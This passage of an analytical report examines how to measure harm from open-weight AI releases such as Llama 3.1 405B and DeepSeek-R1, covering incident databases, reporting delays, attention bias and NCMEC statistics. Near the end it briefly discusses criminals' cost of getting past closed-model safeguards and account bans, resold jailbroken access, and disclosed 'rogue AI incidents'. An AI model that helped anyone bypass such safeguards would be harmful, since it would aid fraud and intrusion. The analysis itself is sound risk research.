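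| Date treated as the release (invented) | Change in monthly reports, one month each side | Change in monthly reports, two months each side |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 1 April | +20 | +6 |
| Publication of weights, 1 May | −10 | −8 |
| First version without refusals, 1 June | −16 | −7 |
| First version for ordinary computers, 1 July | +28 | +14 |

The change in attacks depends on which date is counted as the release, and the variation is noise. Attacks rose by a third, from 84 to 112, once the model ran on ordinary computers, which a critic of open release could cite. A defender could reply that they fell by 9% when the weights came out. The number of attacks was the same in the three months before the announcement and the three months after.

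Tests of statistical significance don't solve this problem if the researcher can pick the comparison. Six dates and four window lengths make 24 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). Real comparisons overlap, which lowers the figure, but it would still be well above 5%.

Researchers can avoid this by fixing the date and window before they look at any harm data:

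1. State the target effect, and use the date of the event that would have come later or not at all.
2. End the baseline before the first announcement or hosted access, whichever came earlier.
3. Set the length of the window from data on exposure. It should last until uptake has levelled off, plus the time attackers need to prepare. If the question concerns a single release, the window must also end when a comparable open-weight model appears. If that happens before uptake has levelled off, the data can't show the full effect of that release.
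4. Publish these choices with a date on them, and later report the results for other reasonable windows alongside the main one.

The rule is harder to follow for past releases, because researchers may already know what happened next. They can limit this problem by applying the same rule to every model on a list that someone else compiled, such as Lambert's timeline. Adjusting the window to suit one case would then change the results for all the others.

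## Counting harm when reports arrive late and attention rises

With the date and window settled, a study needs a count of harm for each month. No database holds that number. Each holds only the events that somebody noticed, reported and entered before the researcher looked:

Records so far = true events × share that anyone ever reports × share of those reports that have arrived

If either share changes around the release date, the records change even when harm does not. News of a powerful model can change both.

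### What the records count

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, which editors compile from news reports and public submissions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These totals are provisional because the database keeps updating its figures for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

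The date an entry is added is a poor guide to when the harm occurred. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 Atherton reported for November 2025 to January 2026. But only 56 of the 148 have event dates in those three months of 2026. Another 53 date from before 2026, and four have no date. Atherton also warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as evidence of how often incidents happen. For example, after seeing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards, which produced a run of entries from one small country.

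Entries also vary widely in scale. In November the AI Incident Database featured a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022 and allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. The database counts the scam as one incident, the same as an apparently AI-generated picture of an injured dog that police in Spokane shared as a real photograph.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and faster monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software gathers AI news daily and language models sort it into "incidents", which caused harm, and "hazards", which plausibly could. The monitor takes in events one to four days old. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a story that returns to the news can count twice. The monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's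 *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

Many of these entries involve no harm. In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Of the 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September, eight were hazards. One was a warning from China's minister of state security, and two more covered the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. As a measure of harm, the total therefore partly reflects how often prominent people express alarm. The total can also fall. It was about 17,048 when the newest entry was dated 16 September, perhaps because the OECD had merged or removed some entries.

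For cyberattacks, researchers can use lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers have used. The official US list is kept by CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 flaws added to it in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in the same part of 2025. Security firms keep their own lists, and the totals differ widely. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counts 495 flaws and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239. Counts of CISA's additions in that period also differ, presumably because they include different things. The monthly figures in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* add up to 146, while Flashpoint gives 82.

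These lists count flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that criminals used against 10,000 companies adds one to the total, the same as a flaw they used against one. The monthly figures also use the date CISA listed a flaw, not the date anyone attacked it. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows that CISA edits old entries too. On 23 November 2026, CISA changed the ransomware status of a flaw from 2024 from "unknown" to "known". Two researchers who downloaded the list just before and just after that change would have counted different numbers of ransomware flaws for the same past month.

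CISA's list doesn't record which tools attackers used. VulnCheck tracks flaws that people discovered with the help of AI, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, which is roughly the rate for all flaws. But that figure doesn't measure how often attackers use AI, because they may have exploited those 14 flaws without it and may have used it to exploit flaws that people found by hand.

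Fraud victims complain to banks, the police and national services such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Researchers can use these complaints to count fraud overall, but not fraud committed with a particular model, because a victim who hears a cloned voice or reads a persuasive message cannot tell what produced it. Complaints can also come late, since someone who has put savings into a fake investment may learn the truth only when trying to withdraw them. The AI Incident Database is a limited substitute. Only 27 of its 148 entries for May to July concern scams, and one of these is about a fake video of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, that helped take nearly $1 million from a pensioner in Ontario about a year earlier.

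Reports of sexual images of children are far more numerous. In the United States they go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the law requires American companies to report suspected material they become aware of. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Members of the public made about 170,000 of them, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies sent more than 75% of the total, so a change in one company's scanning software can move the national figure.

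The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse images and has them taken down. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average rose to 2.8 times its 2025 level. The totals don't show how much of that rise came from more images and how much from more searching.

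Counts of sexual images of adults made without their consent are much sparser. In the AI Incident Database, 12 of the 148 entries are classed as synthetic sexual images, a category that includes both adults and children. In the OECD monitor, a single entry covers the New York authorities' closure of 12 websites with about 1,200 victims.

| Source | Who supplies the reports | Usual delay | Does it name the model? |
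|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors and the public, mostly from news | Days to years | Sometimes, if the news report did |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, through automated sorting | One to four days after the news event | Not as a standard field |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Governments and security firms | A median of 80 days from the flaw's publication (VulnCheck); the delay from the first attack is unknown | No |
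| Fraud complaints | Victims, banks and police | Hours to years | Rarely, because victims cannot see it |
| NCMEC | Companies and the public | Varies, and images can resurface for decades | It names the reporting company, but seldom the model |
| IWF | Its own analysts and the public | Varies, since analysts may find an image long after someone made it | Rarely |

### Reports that arrive late

Suppose a release raises the true number of attacks from 100 a month to 120 and keeps it there. Victims report 40% of each month's attacks in the same month, 30% a month later, 20% two months later and the last 10% three months later. A researcher looks at the records at the end of the third month.

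| Month after the release (invented) | True attacks | Share reported by the end of month 3 | Reports on file | Reports ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% | 108 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 70% | 84 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 40% | 48 | 120 |

The records show 300 attacks in the three months before the release and 240 in the three months after it. All the reports for the earlier period have arrived, but some for the later period have not, so attacks seem to have fallen by 20% when they have really risen by 20%. The monthly figures after the release make it look even less harmful, because they fall steadily from 108 to 48.

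The last column shows the usual correction:

Estimated events = reports so far ÷ share that normally arrives by this point

Insurers use the same method to estimate claims that customers have not yet made, and epidemiologists use it to estimate current infections. The method is least reliable for the latest month. Five extra reports in month 3, which could easily be chance, would raise that month's estimate by 12.5 attacks. Researchers who can wait should leave out the most recent months or re-estimate them once the reports have arrived.

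A researcher could instead count attacks by the date of the report, as in the monthly totals for CISA's list. In the same example, reports would rise from 100 a month to 108, 114 and 118 before reaching 120. This removes the false decline, but the three-month average rises by only 13% because some of the reports that arrive after the release concern attacks from before it.

The correction also assumes that the reporting delay stays the same. Suppose the release has no effect, so attacks remain at 100 a month, but publicity makes victims report faster, with 60% of attacks now reported in the first month, 24% in the second, 15% in the third and 1% in the fourth. At the end of month 3, the files hold 99, 84 and 60 reports for the three months. If the researcher divides these by the old shares, the estimates are 110, 120 and 150, and the release appears to have caused an accelerating rise in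 attacks.

Slower reporting can hide a rise in attacks. If attacks rise from 100 to 120 but only 30% of them appear in the data within the first month, the latest month has 36 reports. The old correction, which assumes 40%, gives an estimate of 90 attacks, so a 20% rise looks like a 10% fall. This could happen if reports arrived faster than staff could process them.

Delays do change. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the firm's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If every flaw's delay shortened by 40 days within a half-year, that half-year would include 40 extra days' worth of listings, so the list would temporarily grow about 22% faster even if attackers exploited no more flaws than before. We can't tell from the median alone whether this happened, because the delay is measured from publication. Attackers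 may have begun exploiting flaws sooner, which would be a sign of greater danger, or the firm may have learned of the attacks sooner.

To measure the delay, a researcher needs the date of each event and the date it entered the records. The AI Incident Database publishes event dates. If a list records only one date or changes old entries, the researcher has to keep dated copies and compare them. CISA's files have a public version history, and 0dayNews has checked the list for changes every hour since October 2026. The researcher can estimate the usual delay from a few months of copies made before a release, then use copies made afterwards to check whether the delay changed.

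### Reports that increase because people are looking

Even after every report has arrived, the records include only some of the harm. Suppose AI is involved in 1,000 fraud cases a month, both before and after a release. Before the release, each case has a 10% chance of entering a database as an AI case. Afterwards, the chance rises to 13% because newspapers are running many stories about the new model.

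| Invented figures | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases a month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Chance that a case enters the records | 10% | 13% | +30% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 130 | +30% |

Recorded cases rise by 30% although the amount of fraud has not changed. Ten years of such records would not fix this, because they would show the same false increase more precisely. A fall in attention can also hide a rise in harm. If journalists lose interest and the chance that a case is recorded falls from 10% to 8%, true cases could rise by a quarter, from 1,000 to 1,250, and the records would still show 100.

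A comparison group corrects for rising attention only if attention rises by the same proportion in both groups. Suppose actual harm stays constant, but the chance that a case is recorded rises from 10% to 13% in the exposed group and from 10% to 11% in the comparison group. Recorded cases then rise by 30% and 10%, so harm in the exposed group appears to have risen by 18% relative to the comparison group (1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18). Attention will probably rise more in the exposed group, because journalists and investigators will look hardest where they expect the new model to do damage.

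The trend in the OECD's data depends on what incidents are divided by. The raw number of incidents has been rising, but the OECD notes on the monitor's front page that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the same data, found the share stable. Neither result rules out that AI has become more harmful. A wave of product launches can lower the share by increasing AI news, even if harm does not fall. If AI harm and AI news both doubled, the share would stay the same.

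Attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing, some themes' share is shrinking, and others' rises and falls. Researchers studying one kind of harm therefore cannot assume that interest in it tracks general interest in AI.

### The surge in reports to NCMEC

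In 2025 a count of this kind misled journalists and legislators. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. In July 2025 the *New York Times*, under a headline about AI-generated images of abuse flooding the internet, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in six months.

Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, according to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn. She writes that almost nobody outside the company knew what those reports were until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's article, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train AI models. Software compared each file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with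 those of known images of abuse. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set the software to accept loose matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". The statistics on AI-related reports therefore included old photographs of real children and some files that showed no abuse.

NCMEC has since confirmed in its annual report that more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon's scans of training data. It added that these reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Amazon says that none of the material was AI-generated. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the files or their hashes, so it could not check this claim.

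The confusion began with the reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user made an illegal image with its model, because a user typed a request for one, or because it found an old photograph in its training data. Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC, which had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, should have changed the form and explained the figures.

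Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025. This is probably the source of the figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which comes from the research institute Childlight. That is about six times the 67,000 reports for 2024, but the comparison should exclude Amazon from both years. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were linked to AI, the other reporters sent only about 36,000 that year, and their total rose elevenfold in 2025.

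NCMEC's breakdown of these other reports shows how varied they are:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 (minimum) |
|---|---|
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool or altered one with it, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
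| Material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn wrote in January that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated material. That claim is too strong, because NCMEC later counted more than 182,000 reports about people who possessed such material, made it or tried to. But these figures don't show how fast the true number grew, because companies were changing how they looked for the material. OpenAI alone sent about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*, which cites an article in *Wired*.

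DeepSeek released R1, a text model that cannot generate images, in January 2025, at the start of the surge. Comparing AI-related reports from the year before its release with those from the year after would still have shown a 22-fold increase.

The same data also contain a large undercount. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that submitted material had labeled just over 11,000 that way. A researcher using the companies' labels would have missed most of this material. Using the tick-box would have produced an overcount, because a million of the ticked reports had nothing to do with AI-made images.

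New laws can change the number of reports as much as new software can. In 2024 the United States began requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for images of abuse. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC thinks the new trafficking figures are closer to the truth, which means the old ones were much too low and the rise is not evidence that the crime quadrupled.

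### Finding out how much of a rise is attention

A negative control is an outcome that the release could not have affected but that rising attention could. If it rises along with reported harm from the model, attention is probably contributing to the increase. For a language model that writes software, accidents involving self-driving taxis are one candidate. The model does not drive the taxis, but the journalists and databases that cover harm from language models also cover these accidents.

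In a hypothetical example, recorded fraud cases rise from 100 to 130 after a release, and recorded taxi accidents rise from 50 to 60 even though the taxis drive no more than before. If attention raised both counts by the same proportion, it accounts for a 20% rise in each, which leaves a rise of about 8% in fraud cases that attention doesn't explain (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). If taxi accidents had also risen by 30%, attention would account for the whole rise in fraud cases.

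A negative control assumes that attention raised reporting of both outcomes equally, which may not be true. A story about AI fraud may lead people to report more fraud but not more taxi accidents. A flat count of taxi accidents would then wrongly suggest that attention hadn't affected the fraud count. A better control is an outcome close to the harm in question, and the same harm at an earlier date can often serve. A new model can't have caused a fraud that took place before anyone had access to it. If old frauds enter the database faster after the release than frauds of the same age did before it, people are looking harder for fraud.

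Researchers can also decide in advance which sources, languages and search terms to use and what counts as a case, then apply the same rules with the same effort to the months before and after the release. Atherton's search of the Kosovan press helped preserve incidents overlooked elsewhere, but it would have been a mistake in a comparison over time unless someone had searched every period and every country equally hard.

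The rules have to cover the sorting as well as the search. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older sorting software with language models. This fell between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so a change in the incident count caused by the new sorting could have been mistaken for an effect of either model. The OECD has been re-sorting its older entries by the new method, which is the right remedy. Even under fixed rules, though, the search will find more cases if newspapers publish twice as many stories about the same amount of fraud.

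An audit addresses that problem by directly estimating the chance that a case is reported. Researchers take a sample of events from a source that doesn't depend on publicity about AI, such as an insurer's claims, and have investigators establish which events involved AI. The investigators should not know whether a case came before or after the release, since they may look harder at the later ones if they do. The researchers then check what share of the AI cases are in the database.

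In the invented fraud example, an audit of 2,000 AI cases from each period might find 200 of the earlier cases and 260 of the later ones in the database, so the chance of a report is 10% before the release and 13% after it. Dividing the recorded cases by these rates gives 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 before the release and 130 ÷ 0.13 = 1,000 after it, which removes the false increase. With only 200 cases from each period, the expected result would be 20 and 26, a difference that could easily be chance. Audits therefore have to be large, which makes them expensive because each case takes an investigator's time.

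NCMEC's review of images was partly like an audit, because staff judged the material themselves instead of accepting the companies' labels. But the review could not reveal images that nobody had reported.

### Misuse that nobody logs

Companies that run closed models can publish reports of the misuse they find on their services. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

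This difference affects what reaches the databases. Atherton lists 148 entries, of which 11 have ChatGPT in the title and others have Grok, Gemini or Claude. No title includes an open-weight model. One entry concerns Google's allegation that a group used Gemini to build websites for text-message scams, which Google could investigate because it runs Gemini. If the group had used a downloaded model, the websites might have been recorded as ordinary fraud, or not at all. The list may partly reflect ChatGPT's popularity, but it is not evidence that people rarely misuse open-weight models.

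Companies do not see everything on their own systems at once either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. These involved its models' own behaviour rather than criminal customers, but they show that records of closed models can also be late. Companies also choose what to publish. If a firm starts to investigate misuse more thoroughly, its product may appear more dangerous than that of a competitor that does not investigate.

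The gap in visibility can even reverse the apparent effect of a release. Suppose records identify the model in 20% of cases involving closed models and 2% of cases involving open-weight ones. After a release, 300 offenders a month switch from closed models to the new open-weight model, which also enables 100 crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

| Monthly cases (invented) | Before the release | After the release |
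|---|---|---|
| True cases with closed models | 800 | 500 |
| True cases with open-weight models | 200 | 600 |
| All true cases | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Recorded cases with closed models | 160 | 100 |
| Recorded cases with open-weight models | 4 | 12 |
| All recorded cases | 164 | 112 |

True harm rises by 10%, but recorded AI harm falls by 32%. Someone who counted only recorded open-weight cases would see them triple and might conclude that the release was a disaster, although most of the increase came from offenders who switched tools. Neither change in recorded cases is close to the effect of the release, which is 100 extra crimes a month.

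A study can avoid this problem by counting harm without asking which model caused it or whether AI was involved. It can count all fraud losses, all intrusions of a certain type or all reported sexual images, then use a comparison group to estimate what the release changed. A thief who switches models but steals the same amount doesn't change the total, and victims don't need to recognise that AI was used. The drawback is that AI may play a part in only a small fraction of the cases. If the 1,100 crimes in the table were among 20,000 frauds of every kind, the extra 100 would raise the total by about 0.5%, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

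## Separating the release from closed models: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1

A count of all frauds or intrusions includes those committed with closed models. Closed models improve in the same months as open-weight ones, so a researcher who sees the count change still has to work out which kind of model caused the change. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 are good tests of whether a release date helps with this, because people have downloaded them more than any other models of their size.

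### What else came out in the same months

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the release dates of most major models. It also combines each model's results on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a higher score means a more capable model. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The main releases from three months before that date to three months after it were:

| 2024 | Closed models (day of the month) | Open-weight models (day of the month) |
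|---|---|---|
| April, from the 23rd | | Phi-3 (23) |
| May | GPT-4o (13), Gemini 1.5 Pro (14), Gemini 1.5 Flash (23) | DeepSeek-V2 (7), Yi-1.5 (13) |
| June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20) | Qwen2-72B (7), Gemma 2 (late June) |
| July | GPT-4o mini (18) | Mistral NeMo (18), Llama 3.1 (23), Mistral Large 2 (24) |
| August | GPT-4o update (6), Grok-2 (13) | |
| September | o1-preview and o1-mini (12), updates of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (24) | Qwen2.5-72B (19), Llama 3.2 90B (late September) |
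| October, to the 23rd | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update (22) | Ministral 8B (16) |

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, in an even busier period:

| 2024–25 | Closed models (day of the month) | Open-weight models (day of the month) |
|---|---|---|
| October, from the 20th | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update (22) | |
| November | GPT-4o update (20) | Mistral Large 2 update (18), Tülu 3 (21) |
| December | Amazon Nova Pro (3), o1 (17), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (19) | Llama 3.3 70B (6), DeepSeek-V3 (26) |
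| January | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking update (21), Qwen2.5-Max (late January), o3-mini (31) | DeepSeek-R1 (20), Mistral Small 3 (late January) |
| February | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro (5), Grok 3 (17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24), GPT-4.5 (27) | |
| March | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25) | Gemma 3 (12), Mistral Small 3.1 (17), DeepSeek-V3 update (24) |
| April, to the 20th | GPT-4.1 (14), o3 and o4-mini (16), Gemini 2.5 Flash (17) | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (5) |

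There were 12 closed releases and 10 other open-weight ones in the six months around Llama 3.1's release, compared with 18 closed and 10 other open-weight releases in the six months around R1's. The update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls in both periods, so a researcher could count its effect in the "after" period for Llama 3.1 and the "before" period for R1.

Researchers need to check release dates because Epoch AI lists two for many models, often one for the first announcement and one for a later version for software developers. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but customers got it on 16 April 2025, three months after R1. Researchers should use the developers' own announcements to settle such cases. Llama 3.1's release date is easy to confirm because Meta (2024) printed it in the model's licence.

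Even with perfect dates, the change in a count of harm is only one number, and many effects add up to it:

Change after the date = effect of the open-weight release + effects of closed releases + effects of other open-weight releases + everything else

A researcher can't work out the separate effects of several releases from one change in the number of attacks. Monthly data help a little, because an effect can't begin before its cause. But suppose that attacks stay at 100 a month through August 2024 and rise to 120 in September (invented figures). Llama 3.1 would produce this pattern if criminals took about two months to put it to use, and so would OpenAI's o1-preview if they used it at once. To choose between these explanations, the researcher would have to know the delay beforehand. Even knowing the delay would not separate the effects of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2, which came out a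 day apart.

Llama 3.1 405B raised the best open-weight score on Epoch AI's index by about 3 points, and R1 raised it by about 7. The best closed score rose by more in the six months around each release, by about 9 points around Llama 3.1 405B and about 11 around R1.

The problem has become worse since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent AI history into three eras and counts only frontier releases, meaning the most capable models of their time. A new one came out every 213 days on average in the first era, up to mid-2024, and every 120 days in the second. In the third, which began in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up an average interval of 51 days. On this narrow count, a six-month study would have included about one frontier release in the first era and would include three or four now.

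### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes the 405B model as competitive with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on more than 150 sets of test questions and on human comparisons. The abstract of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper released the same day, names only GPT-4 as an example of a model that Llama 3 equals.

Later measurements differ on how far Llama 3.1 405B was behind closed models. On Epoch AI's index it scored 129.1, against 128.9 for GPT-4o and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these differences are well within the margin of error. By that measure, Meta had matched GPT-4o in ten weeks. Cloutier and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 405B at 86 out of 100 and GPT-4o at 95.5, using four tests popular at the time that covered school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge. By their figures, no open-weight model matched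 GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, a lag of more than seven months.

Few people could run Llama 3.1 405B themselves. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at their original precision of two bytes each, but a server with eight of the 80-gigabyte chips common at the time holds only 640. Meta therefore supplied a second version with one byte per parameter, which fits on a single server. Meta still acknowledged that the average developer would find a model of this size hard to use.

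Most people did not need their own server, though, because Meta had arranged for more than 25 companies to offer services for its new models on the first day. People in the United States could also try the 405B model in WhatsApp. Meta released improved versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at the same time, and changed its licence so that developers could use the large model's output to train others. Because the announcement, the weights, third-party hosting and the smaller versions all came on the same day, the release is easy to date, but a study of it cannot separate their effects.

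Llama 3.1 405B did not stay ahead of other open-weight models for long. Mistral Large 2 came out the next day and scored 127.6 on Epoch AI's index, too close to Llama's score to show which model was better. Mistral's licence ruled out commercial use, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal. In September, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.4 with about a sixth as many parameters, so it was also much easier to run. If the effect of one release lasts only until a rival matches it, Meta's decision brought the harm from this class of model forward by two months at most, and perhaps by a single day. That would hold even if the class as a whole did great damage. This estimate excludes harm that outlasts the head start and any help that Meta's publications gave to its rivals.

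We can learn much more from Llama 3.1's release date if harm stayed flat afterwards than if it rose. If a reliable count of harm stayed flat from April to October 2024, the effects of all 23 releases add up to roughly zero. Provided that none of them reduced harm and that defences did not improve enough to hide an increase, each effect must then be close to zero, including that of Llama 3.1. If the count rose, any of the 23 releases could have caused it.

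### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.9, between o1-preview (136.0), released four months earlier, and the full o1 (142.8), released in December. The margin of error is wide enough that R1 may have equalled o1. Cloutier and colleagues rate R1 lower, 12.1 points behind the closed frontier at the start of the reasoning era. On their measure, DeepSeek did not close that gap until it updated R1 in May 2025.

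R1 has 671 billion parameters, which made it even harder to run than Llama 3.1 405B. But on the day it released R1, DeepSeek also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, including one with 14 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte per parameter, that model takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer, though it is much less capable than R1.

DeepSeek also offered R1 in a free app and as a cheap hosted service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes an analysis by Ege Erdil from that January which found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The release made news around the world, and share prices fell sharply. R1's release date therefore marks a bundle of changes:

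- Anyone could download, modify and privately run the weights.
- Anyone could use the full model free of charge in an app, on computers that DeepSeek controlled.
- Software developers could use a reasoning model at a far lower price.
- Millions of people heard about what AI could do, including criminals, victims and journalists.

Only the first of these depends on open weights. DeepSeek could have launched the app and the hosted service, and received much of the publicity, with a closed model. If fraud rose in February 2025, a critic of open weights would need evidence that the offenders used downloaded copies or other companies' hosting rather than DeepSeek's own service. Publicity can also raise reported harm without any rise in actual harm.

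Evidence about what people did with R1 is weak. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) writes that the model alarmed policymakers, and cites its score of over 90% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The test comes from the American research organisation MITRE, and De Gregorio acknowledges that such tests have limits. The score shows that R1 contained a lot of relevant knowledge, but doesn't show whether anyone used it to carry out an attack. Nobody has a count of the crimes people committed with downloaded copies of R1 or Llama 3.1 405B.

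Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, since R1 has nearly 25 million downloads. But if it is roughly right, criminals may also have found R1 less useful than the headlines suggested, and a quiet 2025 would be little evidence about the more practical models that followed.

R1 is a better case to study than Llama 3.1 405B in one respect, because it advanced open-weight models by twice as much and rivals took longer to match it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached almost the same score on 29 April 2025, 99 days later. R1 may have brought open-weight models of this ability forward by more than that, since DeepSeek's publications may have helped Alibaba. But the release date can show at most the combined effect of R1's weights, app, low price and publicity, mixed with the effects of the 28 other releases. One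 of those was o3-mini, a closed reasoning model that came out 11 days after R1 and scored slightly higher. From then on, anyone who wanted this level of ability for a crime could use either an open-weight model or a closed one.

### When a closed model could do the same job

If criminals can get round a closed model's safeguards, an open-weight model of equal ability gives them no new capabilities. But it may be cheaper, more reliable and more private, and nobody can ban them from using it. Its marginal risk comes from these differences.

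The main ones can be put into a formula:

Cost per successful task = (price of an attempt + chance of a ban × cost of a new account) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

An attempt can fail because the model refuses or because it isn't capable enough. In this invented example, the open-weight model is slightly less capable than the closed one but never refuses:

| Invented figures | Closed model, weak safeguards | Closed model, strong safeguards | Open-weight model |
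|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an attempt | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Chance of a ban per attempt | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Cost of a new account | $40 | $40 | none needed |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Cost per successful task | $28 | $400 | $15 |

Releasing the open-weight model lowers the criminal's cost from $28 to $15 if closed models have weak safeguards, and from $400 to $15 if they have strong ones. The marginal risk of open-weight models can therefore rise because closed models have become safer, even if the open-weight models have not changed.

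A lower cost leads to more crime only if cost was holding criminals back. Saving $13 makes little difference to someone who expects to steal $100,000, but could matter a great deal to someone who sends thousands of fraudulent messages and earns a few dollars from each. The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest. A company that runs a closed model may keep records that identify the offender, and a cautious criminal might pay far more than $13 to avoid that.

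Prices differ widely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the cost of running models on cyber tasks that they always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, or 60% less. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, or 98% less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the actual costs may have been different.

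Open and closed models also differ in their safeguards. AISI found that refusals by recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models.

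These results suggest that an open-weight release in 2026 removes a real obstacle, at least for people with little skill or patience. They are weaker evidence about determined criminals, who would keep trying after a few simple techniques failed. Anthropic also tested only its own closed models, and a criminal would look for the company with the weakest safeguards. To estimate the effect of a release, researchers would need to know how often skilled attackers succeed against the least protected closed model that is capable enough for the crime.

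**Criminal services.** Some criminals pay for a service built on a model instead of using the model directly. The seller may run an open-weight model or resell access to a closed one after bypassing its safeguards, and the customer may not know which. De Gregorio gives the example of Xanthorox AI, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Its makers designed it for cyberattacks and for use on private infrastructure. The use of private infrastructure suggests an open-weight model, since outsiders can't normally run a closed model on their own machines, but De Gregorio doesn't identify the model. The service appeared within months of R1's release, but its makers could have chosen from dozens of earlier open-weight models, so the timing isn't evidence that they used R1.

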